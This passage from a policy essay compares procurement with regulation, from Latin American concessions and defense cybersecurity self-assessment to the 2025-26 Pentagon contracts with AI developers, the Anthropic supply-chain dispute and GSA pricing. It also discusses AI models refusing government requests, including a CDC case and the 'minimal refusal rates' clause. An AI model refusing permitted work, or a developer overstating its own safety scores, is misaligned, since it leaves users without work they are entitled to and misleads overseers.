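Priest acknowledged that a company can enforce a contract in court, which gives contracts one advantage over a commission. Levy and Spiller (1994) made a similar point when they compared telecommunications in several countries. A license with fixed terms reassures investors because the government can't easily change it, but it adapts badly. A regulator can adapt, but investors will trust it only if enforceable laws restrain it and politicians can't simply rewrite those laws. Where these conditions were missing, Levy and Spiller concluded, a license was the better way to attract investment. Where protections were weakest, the government might have to own the service. Crocker and Masten put the United States among the countries where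 a commission offers a good balance.

The rigidity of a license is mostly a drawback for AI safety. A developer might welcome a guarantee that its safety obligations won't change for ten years, but the public would be stuck with them. Also, Levy and Spiller studied whether companies kept investing, not whether they kept their promises to customers.

### Latin American concessions with and without a regulator

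A concession lets a private firm run a public service, such as a water system or a toll road, for a fixed period and keep the revenue, while the government usually still owns the assets. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) used World Bank data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted a contract as renegotiated if the parties made a significant change that it had not provided for, for example to prices, investment, service standards or length. Scheduled price reviews did not count.

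By this measure, the parties renegotiated 30% of the concessions. The share was 41.5% excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright. It was 74% in water and sanitation, 55% in transport and about 10% in electricity. The contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award.

Operators alone asked for 61% of the renegotiations, governments alone for 26%, and both together for the rest. The changes mostly favored operators. Prices rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and the operator got more time to meet its investment targets in 69%. Early changes that favor the winner are what one would expect from buy-in bids, so this record looks much worse than the cable surveys did. But some of the renegotiations were due to bad luck. These firms earned local currency but often borrowed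 in dollars, so a devaluation like Mexico's in 1994 or Brazil's in 1999 could ruin an operator that had bid honestly.

Guasch then compared renegotiation rates for different kinds of concession:

| Higher rate of renegotiation | Lower rate of renegotiation |
|---|---|
| No regulator in place: 61% | Regulator in place: 17% |
| Award by competitive bidding: 46% | Award by direct negotiation: 8% |
| Winner offered the lowest price to users: 60% | Winner offered the highest payment to the government: 11% |
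| Contract required specific investments: 70% | Contract set performance targets: 18% |
| Regulation by price cap: 42% | Regulation by rate of return: 13% |

The first row bears most directly on whether bidding can replace regulation. Governments had awarded 78% of the concessions competitively, so most of the regulators were supervising firms that had won a competition. Guasch's explanation is that a professional regulator can examine an operator's finances and reject weak claims, so operators who expect this make fewer claims.

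Guasch warns against concluding from the second row that competition makes things worse. A firm that negotiates directly with a government can get generous terms at the start and then have no reason to ask for more, so a stable contract can still be a bad one. The two groups also covered different services. Leaving out telecommunications, 78% of the negotiated awards were in energy, where renegotiation was rare, compared with 21% of the competitive ones. If contracts had been renegotiated at the average rate for their sector, however they were awarded, the rate would have been about 20% for negotiated awards and 51% for competitive ones, using the electricity figure for all of energy. So the mix of services could account for most of the gap, although the sector averages partly reflect how governments made the awards.

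The rows on price and investment suggest which promises last. A firm that offers the government a large payment must hand over the money and loses it if it walks away, whereas a firm that offers users low prices has paid nothing and can threaten to leave. A safety promise resembles the low price because it costs a bidder nothing on the day of the award. The comparison between award criteria has the same weakness as the one between competitive and negotiated awards. Governments had mostly used the lowest-price rule in particular sectors, so the effect of the award criterion was weaker when Guasch analyzed water and transport separately.

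Contracts that required specific investments led to arguments about what counted, and some firms claimed that severance pay did. A promise by an AI developer to spend a certain sum on safety would invite similar arguments, and Guasch would advise the buyer to specify results instead. That is good advice for water pressure or road repairs, but it is harder to follow for AI, where the results that matter most may be rare disasters.

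### Why a regulator may not explain the whole difference

A gap of 44 percentage points is large, but governments did not assign regulators at random. A government that sets up a regulator before inviting bids is probably careful in other ways too. It may write clearer contracts, reject implausible bids, or be less open to bribes. Regulators may also have been more common in sectors where renegotiation was rare anyway.

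Guasch used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor changed the probability of renegotiation, holding the others constant. Having a regulator lowered that probability by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the version of the model, which was one of the largest effects he found. He found little evidence that the regulator had to be independent of the government. He thought this might be because few regulators in the region were independent and independence is hard to measure.

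Another problem is that the definition of renegotiation excluded scheduled reviews. A regulator could adjust an operator's terms every few years through its normal procedures without those changes appearing in the data, while the same adjustments without a regulator would have required new negotiations. Part of the gap may therefore exist because regulators handled change in a more orderly way, not because there was less of it. That would still be an advantage, but a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

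A narrower study removes some of these doubts. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) covers only water and transport concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, so rates in energy and telecommunications could not distort the results. The parties had renegotiated 162 of the 307 concessions, and the researchers studied the 53 cases in which the firm had started the process. After accounting for economic growth, elections and the quality of the country's bureaucracy, they found that firms were clearly less likely to renegotiate where a regulator had existed from the start.

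But the terms of a contract depend partly on how risky the project is. A government may guarantee a minimum income, for example, because it knows that a toll road might attract little traffic. The researchers therefore predicted each contract term from the characteristics of the country and the sector, and used the prediction in place of the actual term. In three of the five versions of this analysis, the effect of the regulator was no longer statistically significant. Guasch and colleagues suggest that regulators may help mainly by getting governments to choose better terms, in which case controlling for the terms would hide their contribution. That is plausible, but the result is also consistent with regulators having a weaker effect. The researchers also corrected only for the choice of contract terms, not for whether a regulator existed, so their method can't rule out that better governments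 were more likely to have one.

The evidence on competition is also mixed. After the same correction, firms that had won their concession through bidding were less likely to demand new terms, which supports Demsetz. But in a follow-up, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006) found that bidding made government-initiated renegotiation 10 to 12 percentage points more likely. They considered several explanations, including firms bidding too low in order to win, but could not distinguish between them.

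It is not always clear who really started a renegotiation. Guasch's book attributes 57% of renegotiations in transport and 66% in water to operators alone, whereas the narrower study, which uses the same World Bank data for five countries, attributes only a third to firms. The researchers note that some governments stepped in because the operator was performing badly. A study of AI contracts would have this problem too, since an agency might propose dropping a requirement that it already knew the developer could not meet.

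### Governments that break their own promises

Governments also broke their promises. In the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, the regional government cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. In the Argentine province of Tucumán, a new administration tried to limit price increases that its predecessor had agreed to, and the water company abandoned the concession in 1996. The 2006 study found that governments were more likely to reopen contracts in the year after a national election.

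A regulator also made these renegotiations less likely, though the effect was about half as large as for those started by firms. It was strongest in the more corrupt countries. This complicates the lesson from Levy and Spiller, who favored licenses where institutions were weak. In these concessions, a regulator alongside the contract seems to have protected companies from politicians as well as protecting customers from companies. An AI developer that has negotiated limits on how an agency may use its model would want similar protection from a new administration.

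When a concession fails, the public may pay for it. Mexico awarded concessions for 52 toll highways in the early 1990s. The government bailed out the program in 1997, at an estimated cost of $7 billion to $12 billion, or 1% to 1.7% of the country's annual output. Like Oakland, the government had a half-working network that it could not do without.

Guasch still thought governments should award concessions by competition, and he proposed ways to make winners keep their promises. He said a government should examine any bid that looks too good and either reject it or demand a larger performance bond. It should hold the winner to its offer even if the winner abandons the contract as a result. A firm that asks to renegotiate should pay a substantial fee, refundable if its claim is justified, and an outside panel should help review the claim. He also wanted a capable regulator in place before the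 first award. An agency could add the fee and the bond to its AI contracts without creating a new institution, but someone would still have to judge whether a developer's request to renegotiate was justified.

### What it costs to change a highway contract

Changing a contract can be expensive even when nobody acts in bad faith. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, used highway paving contracts to estimate what they call adaptation costs, which are the costs of a change beyond the extra labor and materials. These include the costs of disrupted schedules, haggling and legal disputes.

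*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a working paper by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), explains their method most fully, using contracts from California's transportation department, Caltrans. State engineers list the work a project needs and estimate the quantities, and each contractor bids a price per unit. The contractor with the lowest total wins. The estimates are always somewhat wrong, and sometimes the engineers find that the road needs work that was not on the list. The state and the contractor then agree on extra payments.

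The researchers infer the adaptation cost from the bids because they cannot observe it directly. Experienced contractors can guess from the plans which projects are likely to change. If an expected extra $1 were pure profit, a contractor would lower its bid by $1 to improve its chances of winning, and if it only just covered the cost of the change, the bid would stay the same. For certain kinds of change, contractors raised their bids by about $2 for each extra $1 they later received. By this logic, a change that paid them $1 must have cost them about $3.

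The bids could also be higher because difficult projects cost more and change more often. The researchers therefore controlled for the state's cost estimate, the contractor's distance from the site and the contractor's identity. As another check, they used differences in how willing Caltrans engineers are to approve extra payments. The choice of supervising engineer affects the payments but should not affect the difficulty of the work. The estimated costs remained large in this check.

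In the published version, adaptation costs account for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, or roughly $54,000 to $100,000 on a $715,000 paving job. The publicly traded contractors in the working paper's sample reported profit margins below 3%. Fiercer competition could save the state little because there is not much profit left to bid away, but better plans could save it a good deal.

The result is evidence against buy-in bidding in this industry, because contractors who expected changes mostly bid higher at the start. They did exploit the rules in smaller ways. Suppose the state expects a job to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, but a contractor can see that it will need 30,000 tons and 7,000 yards. By raising its asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 and cutting its sidewalk price from $9 to $5, the contractor keeps its total bid the same but collects $20,000 more.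 The researchers found that this manipulation raised bids only modestly. Caltrans can reject a badly unbalanced bid, and it can renegotiate the price of an item when the quantity is off by more than 25%.

Those safeguards depend on staff engineers who know what asphalt should cost and watch the work. The estimate therefore measures what changes cost under close supervision, with no unsupervised highways for comparison. A regulator would face adaptation costs too, because a new safety rule disrupts a developer's work just as a change order disrupts a paving crew's. The paving estimate is a reason to expect frequent changes to AI contracts to be expensive, but AI contracts change for different reasons, so the percentage may not carry over.

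### Contractors who graded their own cybersecurity

Defense contractors' promises about cybersecurity are the closest match to AI safety promises. A buyer can't tell from a delivered part whether the supplier protected the design files, and the harm may fall on someone else. From the end of 2017, defense contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, but the Defense Department mostly took their word that they did.

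In a 2019 audit of a small group of contractors, the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place. The failures included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities. Contracting offices had no process for verifying that a company met the requirements, before or after awarding a contract. The audit shows that firms could break their security commitments and keep their contracts without the department noticing, but it can't show how common this was across the industry because the auditors did not choose the companies at random.

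The department then began asking contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case. The rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne had paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims brought by a former cybersecurity manager.

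These cases show that the law can punish a false promise about security, but enforcement depended on an outsider who measured the company's systems or an insider willing to sue. The Justice Department can act only on cases it hears about, so a handful of settlements is weak evidence of how many other contractors overstated their scores. An AI developer that grades its own safeguards would have the same opportunity to overstate its score, and an agency relying on that score would know no more than the Defense Department did.

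The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking contractors' security before they can win certain awards. As first designed, it would have required every contractor to be certified by an outside assessor. A 2021 revision let many firms continue to assess themselves. According to Tillipman, industry pushback narrowed the program and slowed its rollout for years.

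In November 2025 a defense procurement clause began enforcing CMMC wherever the department specified a certification level, at first mainly through self-assessments. As of mid-2026, the department planned to start the next phase that November, more than seven years after the Inspector General's audit. Many contractors with sensitive information would then need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. A delay that long would be unacceptable in AI safety because models change far too quickly.

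FedRAMP, the cloud authorization program, relied on outside checks much earlier. A cloud provider generally needs an independent assessment before agencies can use its service, and must keep reporting on its security afterward. Agencies can reuse the results, so a small office does not have to repeat a technical review it lacks the staff to do. Tillipman expects agencies to want something similar for frontier models, because most acquisition teams can't assess a model's abilities on their own.

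Both programs work through purchasing, so they are evidence that a government can build serious oversight without a general regulator for the industry. But competition did not provide that oversight. Contractors were already competing for defense work, and the department still had to write a common standard, accredit assessors and make certification a condition of the award. These steps turned what bidders had promised into a minimum requirement, and the department paid to have compliance checked.

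Cybersecurity was also easier to assess than frontier AI. Assessors could start from a published list of 110 requirements and check many of them by inspecting a company's systems. Researchers have no equally settled list for frontier AI, so an assessor who confirmed that a developer had run every test in its contract would still not know whether they were the right ones.

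## Contract records: the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

The Defense Department wanted its contractors to keep their cybersecurity promises, even when it failed to check them. But by early 2026 it saw AI developers' limits on how the military may use a model as a defect in the product and wanted developers to remove them. Court rulings, contract files and company statements document the dispute, although the government has blacked out much of the contract text. The court papers call the department the Department of War, the name the administration adopted in 2025.

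### Four parallel awards

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI received its award first, and the office then added the other three under individual contracts, according to DefenseScoop. Anthropic's award was a two-year other transaction agreement for a prototype, so the standard procurement rules did not apply.

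It is unclear how much competition there was for the awards. The office said it had made them using its "organic acquisition authority" and did not mention a competition. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had received "undue consideration" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). White House guidance that encourages competition in AI purchasing exempts national security systems, as her office noted in an earlier statement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Warren and a Republican colleague, Eric Schmitt, had introduced a bill that would direct the department to use competitive awards for AI.

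Four of the leading developers received the same contract ceiling, and the public documents do not show whether a stronger safety promise would have helped any of them. The office may still have held a competition by inviting proposals and ranking them privately.

The result was closer to what Chadwick called competition within the field than to a franchise. The department paid four developers to do similar work at the same time, so it could compare them and shift business among them. As long as it did not come to depend on one of the four, it was in a much stronger position than Oakland, which had only one cable operator and a half-built network.

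### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract files. The news site obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The files cover the four original agreements and some later amendments.

All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to brief officials on how their models performed and were likely to develop. In return, they could receive sensitive information, including briefings on military missions and threats. They also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models. This is the closest to a safety commitment among the terms that The Intercept reports from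 all four agreements. Since every company accepted it, it probably served as a minimum requirement and gave none of them an advantage.

The forecasting duty requires a company to describe risks but not to reduce them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts so far had contained little evidence, and that companies had a conflict of interest in reporting on their own risks. The defense contractors that scored their own cybersecurity had the same conflict.

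Later amendments added work that the government has redacted. The February 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement also contains a "System Oversight" section, which is entirely redacted. The title suggests supervision after the award, but outsiders cannot tell who supervises whom or what the supervisor may do. The released Google and xAI files have no such section, but this does not show that those companies accepted weaker terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

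### "Any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) describes how the dispute began, mostly from facts that neither side contested.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed work that ordinary customers could not do, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then made the July 2025 award.

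In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic it would have to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Tillipman.

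Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft terms from December to March. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the limits.

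Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency, including civilian ones, to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

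The government had reopened terms that it had accepted, as some governments did with the Latin American concessions that Guasch studied. The comparison is inexact because the talks were partly about new uses of Claude that the 2025 agreement did not cover. Anthropic could reasonably see the demand as a change to the existing agreement, and the department as a condition of a larger one.

### OpenAI's terms

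Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the deal reflected the company's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI therefore seemed to have obtained the limits that the department had just refused Anthropic.

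The terms Anthropic sought and those OpenAI accepted differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Tillipman notes that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and described the limits by referring to existing laws and department policies, which the government applies. OpenAI said the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed. That term, if enforceable, would matter most if the department later loosened its policy on autonomous weapons.

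Public criticism came quickly. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By March 2 Altman had announced amendments. One barred the department, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. Altman admitted the original deal had been "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

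Tillipman doubts that the new wording adds much. The phrase about applicable laws may mean only that the department must do what the law already requires. The word "intentionally" could exclude information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. The main limits in these agreements therefore come from the public law that competitive bidding is supposed to make less necessary.

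OpenAI's agreement has weaker wording than Anthropic's did, but it may still be easier to enforce. In the penalty calculation used earlier, OpenAI has a better chance of detecting a breach. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts on the version of Claude built for national security users and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy there. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or an admission. When a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, control access to them, use automated filters to check for prohibited uses and keep staff with security clearances involved.

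That advantage depends on OpenAI's account of a contract that outsiders cannot read. Tillipman also points out a conflict between the filters and the main term. If a filter blocks something the department considers lawful, the published text does not settle which prevails. Altman told employees he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was relying on the quality of OpenAI's models to protect the filters.

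### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a released amendment, labeled P00003, describes models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had accepted a version of that amendment.

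OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. By its account, the released file was an earlier draft, and the department removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days after that it was not the final version. A department spokesperson then said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract, which would be true even if the signed contract had included it and a later amendment had replaced it.

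The final text would show whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but neither side had provided it to The Intercept, which disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The present evidence is not enough to say that OpenAI accepted it. It is much clearer that the department wanted the clause, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed it.

A low refusal rate can be safe. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A public health agency has good reasons to ask questions about diseases that a model should not answer for everyone. But refusals are much easier to measure than harm from misuse. A buyer that scored bids on low refusal rates would reward developers for removing useful and useless safeguards alike.

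### Two lawsuits with different results

The department had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. Section 3252 of the defense procurement code, which concerns national security systems, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under the 2018 act.

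Anthropic challenged the first designation and the president's order in California, where Judge Lin temporarily blocked them on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

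On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the statute. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation, but it later backed away. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The ruling did not oblige the department to buy anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the result as leaving the military free to choose another supplier while barring the wider campaign against the company.

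On September 25 a divided D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result under the 2018 act, holding in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had ample support for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left officials unsure that Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

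The two courts applied different statutes, which explains some of the disagreement. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the D.C. Circuit did not require bad intent. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product just by controlling what it does. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deceptive sabotage, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable.

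On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands. If it survives, a developer that insists on a limit risks losing the contract, and the government could also bar other contractors from using its model in their work for the department. Bidders would then have a strong reason not to propose such limits.

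### Who should decide what the military may do

The department holds that an elected government, acting within the law, decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. On this view, a supplier's limits shift decisions about war to unelected executives, who could interpret those limits more broadly in the middle of a conflict.

As examples, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation in question. Still, a commander could reasonably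 worry that even a supplier that cannot switch off its model can start an argument about the contract at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that it may supply a critical tool while reserving control over lawful uses.

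Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he did not think Claude could yet choose and strike targets safely without a person involved, and a mistake could be catastrophic. His reason for the surveillance limit was legal. He argued that AI makes it possible to learn far more about Americans than legislators had anticipated, for example by analyzing commercial data, as The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* reports. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

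A developer has a better claim to set limits on grounds of reliability than on grounds of surveillance. The developer knows its model's weaknesses, the department can test whether it is right about them, and the limit can end when the model improves. Surveillance is harder for a company to settle by contract. If the law has a gap, Congress can close it for every supplier, whereas Anthropic's limit would protect Americans only from surveillance done with Claude. Amodei could reply that Congress had not done so, and that a company does not have to supply a tool in the meantime. Judge Lin and Thayer would both accept that reply if Anthropic had declined the work. They disagree about whether the government may punish a company that wanted to keep both the work and its limits.

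### "Regulation by contract"

Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, argues that both sides expected a contract to do something it cannot do. Under the approach she calls "regulation by contract", rules about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are negotiated privately, bind only the companies that sign, and can change without public debate. OpenAI's chief executive announced the company's surveillance terms on social media and amended them within days. The amendment improved the terms, but officials and a company could weaken them just as quickly, and in private.

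She also objects to starting from "any lawful use", which makes each safeguard an exception the developer has to justify. At the same time, the administration is removing many default rules from federal procurement, so more depends on what each company negotiates. She wants Congress and the courts to decide these questions instead.

A statute would not solve everything, because the department would still be the first to interpret it in secret operations, and courts have just disagreed about what a supply chain statute means. But a statute would apply to Google, xAI and OpenAI alike, so no company could win business by accepting weaker limits. Procurement cannot easily achieve that when the buyer wants the weaker limits.

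### Competition when the buyer wants fewer limits

If the buyer in a scoring auction marks bids down for each limit on use, the bidder with the most limits ranks last, and adding bidders makes it more likely that one will set no limits. Altman described this pressure when he told employees he assumed that xAI would effectively tell the department, "We'll do whatever you want." After Anthropic refused, the department quickly reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for its classified networks. The Decoder later counted eight companies with such deals and presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

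Neeman and Orosel's licensing scheme also relies on a supplier that is easy to replace. The theory held insofar as the threat of replacement by a rival was real and the department acted on it within hours. But their regulator wants good service for the public, so the threat makes the supplier provide it, whereas here it put pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits.

Competition did not remove every safeguard. OpenAI said that it kept its filters and three limits, and it strengthened the wording on surveillance after the boycott. That pressure came from consumers and employees, who could object only because OpenAI had published part of the agreement. They could not have objected to the wording of the sections that the government blacked out.

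The military's dependence on Claude complicated the bargaining for both sides. Claude ran on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defense contractor, and was reportedly suggesting targets in the war with Iran. According to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on it so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. This helps explain why Hegseth threatened both to exclude Claude as a danger and to seize it as essential. The two threats are compatible as ways to make a supplier give in, although, as Judge Lin observed, they contradict each other as findings about security.

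The government's power over Anthropic went far beyond the contract. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in business, while the agreement was worth at most $200 million. Oakland, by contrast, had waived most of its cable company's fine. Governments can evidently impose severe penalties when they are determined to, but the department penalized Anthropic for refusing to drop a limit. That doesn't show that an agency would be as firm with a developer that skipped its safety tests.

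A single case this unusual cannot show how often buyers push for weaker terms. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the exclusion powers, although it also accepted that the government had real concerns about Claude's reliability as a supplier. The dispute took place just before and during a war, between officials and executives who were criticizing each other in public. If Judge Lin is right that the government was punishing a critic, a less hostile administration might have bought from another company without taking further action.

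Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the contracts can tell whether the military has kept within OpenAI's limits, whether the companies' risk forecasts are any good, or what "System Oversight" involves. The dispute concerned only limits on use, and the department seems to have been demanding about security and testing. It and its cloud providers, not Anthropic, tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. A buyer can therefore want a model that is secure and predictable for its own purposes while rejecting limits that protect other people from the buyer.

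## Purchasing records: AI for civilian agencies and state governments

The Pentagon used the prospect of contracts to push developers toward fewer limits. Civilian agencies had an easier start, because in August 2025 developers were offering their models for almost nothing. The deals came through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software prices for the whole federal government. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could use Claude for up to a year for $1. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for the same price, and Google charged $0.47 for Gemini. GSA's *OneGov IT* page later listed xAI's Grok at $0.42, Perplexity, an AI search service, at $0.25, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant as free for the first year.

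By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for these tools, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The developers were clearly competing for customers, but deals were open to all of them, so none had to promise more on safety than a rival to get one.

Ask Sage, a small company that sells its own AI platform to agencies, protested the deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It alleged that GSA had avoided competition, broken pricing rules, accepted products that did not meet federal security requirements and exposed agencies to lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). GAO, which also hears contract protests, dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests that December without ruling on those allegations. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) treats the ChatGPT deal as a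 change to GSA's existing contract with the reseller Carahsoft, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts.

GSA says that OneGov agreements come from competitive processes and that agencies still have to follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. But quotes are unlikely to change an agency's choice much when one product costs $1. A rival that had spent more on safeguards would have to charge for them, and an agency would need a strong reason to pay the higher price.

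### An introductory price or a buy-in bid

The cheap deals began to expire in September 2026. GSA (2026) announced that from October OpenAI would charge by usage at half its normal rate for 27 months, with no minimum order. Anthropic extended its $1 deal by a month and then switched to usage-based charges at a 40% discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google kept its price at $0.47 and extended its deal twice, most recently to the end of February 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

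GSA's figures allow a rough estimate of what agencies might now pay. GSA credits the AI deals with saving $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If it measured those savings against commercial prices over about a year, the same use at OpenAI's half price would cost $200 per employee. An agency with 10,000 employees would go from paying $1 to paying about $2 million. The real bill could be much lower, because many employees with access may hardly use the tools.

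A jump like this would be expected if the developers had made buy-in bids. Federal procurement rules warn agencies about this kind of "buying-in." Tillipman argues that the discounts undermine agencies' bargaining power. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March.

The innocent explanation is that these were introductory prices, which are common in software. The deals had public end dates and, unlike Oakland's cable company, no developer asked to change its terms early. In December 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, already expected the price to rise. GSA says it launched the deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. An agency that disliked the trial could leave, and under the new terms would owe nothing.

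The innocent explanation fits the dates better than the prices. Before the deals expired, Carahsoft told customers on its Gemini page only that they would have to renew at a per-user price. It mentioned tiers based on the number of users on its ChatGPT page and gave no renewal terms on its Claude page. Agencies therefore knew when the trial would end, but mostly not what they would pay to continue. That is a weaker charge than a buy-in bid. The size of the new discounts cannot settle it, because GSA calculates them from prices the developers set. Comparing the agencies' prices with what large private customers pay for the same use would give better evidence.

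The change in price did not come with weaker conditions. OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's terms for AI contracts, and GSA had not yet published a draft of those terms when it signed the $1 deals. In the Latin American concessions Guasch studied, by contrast, renegotiation often gave operators both higher prices and more time to meet their obligations. But GSA wrote the new terms for all its AI suppliers, so they are not evidence that OpenAI offered more safety to keep its customers.

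### What it costs to leave Claude

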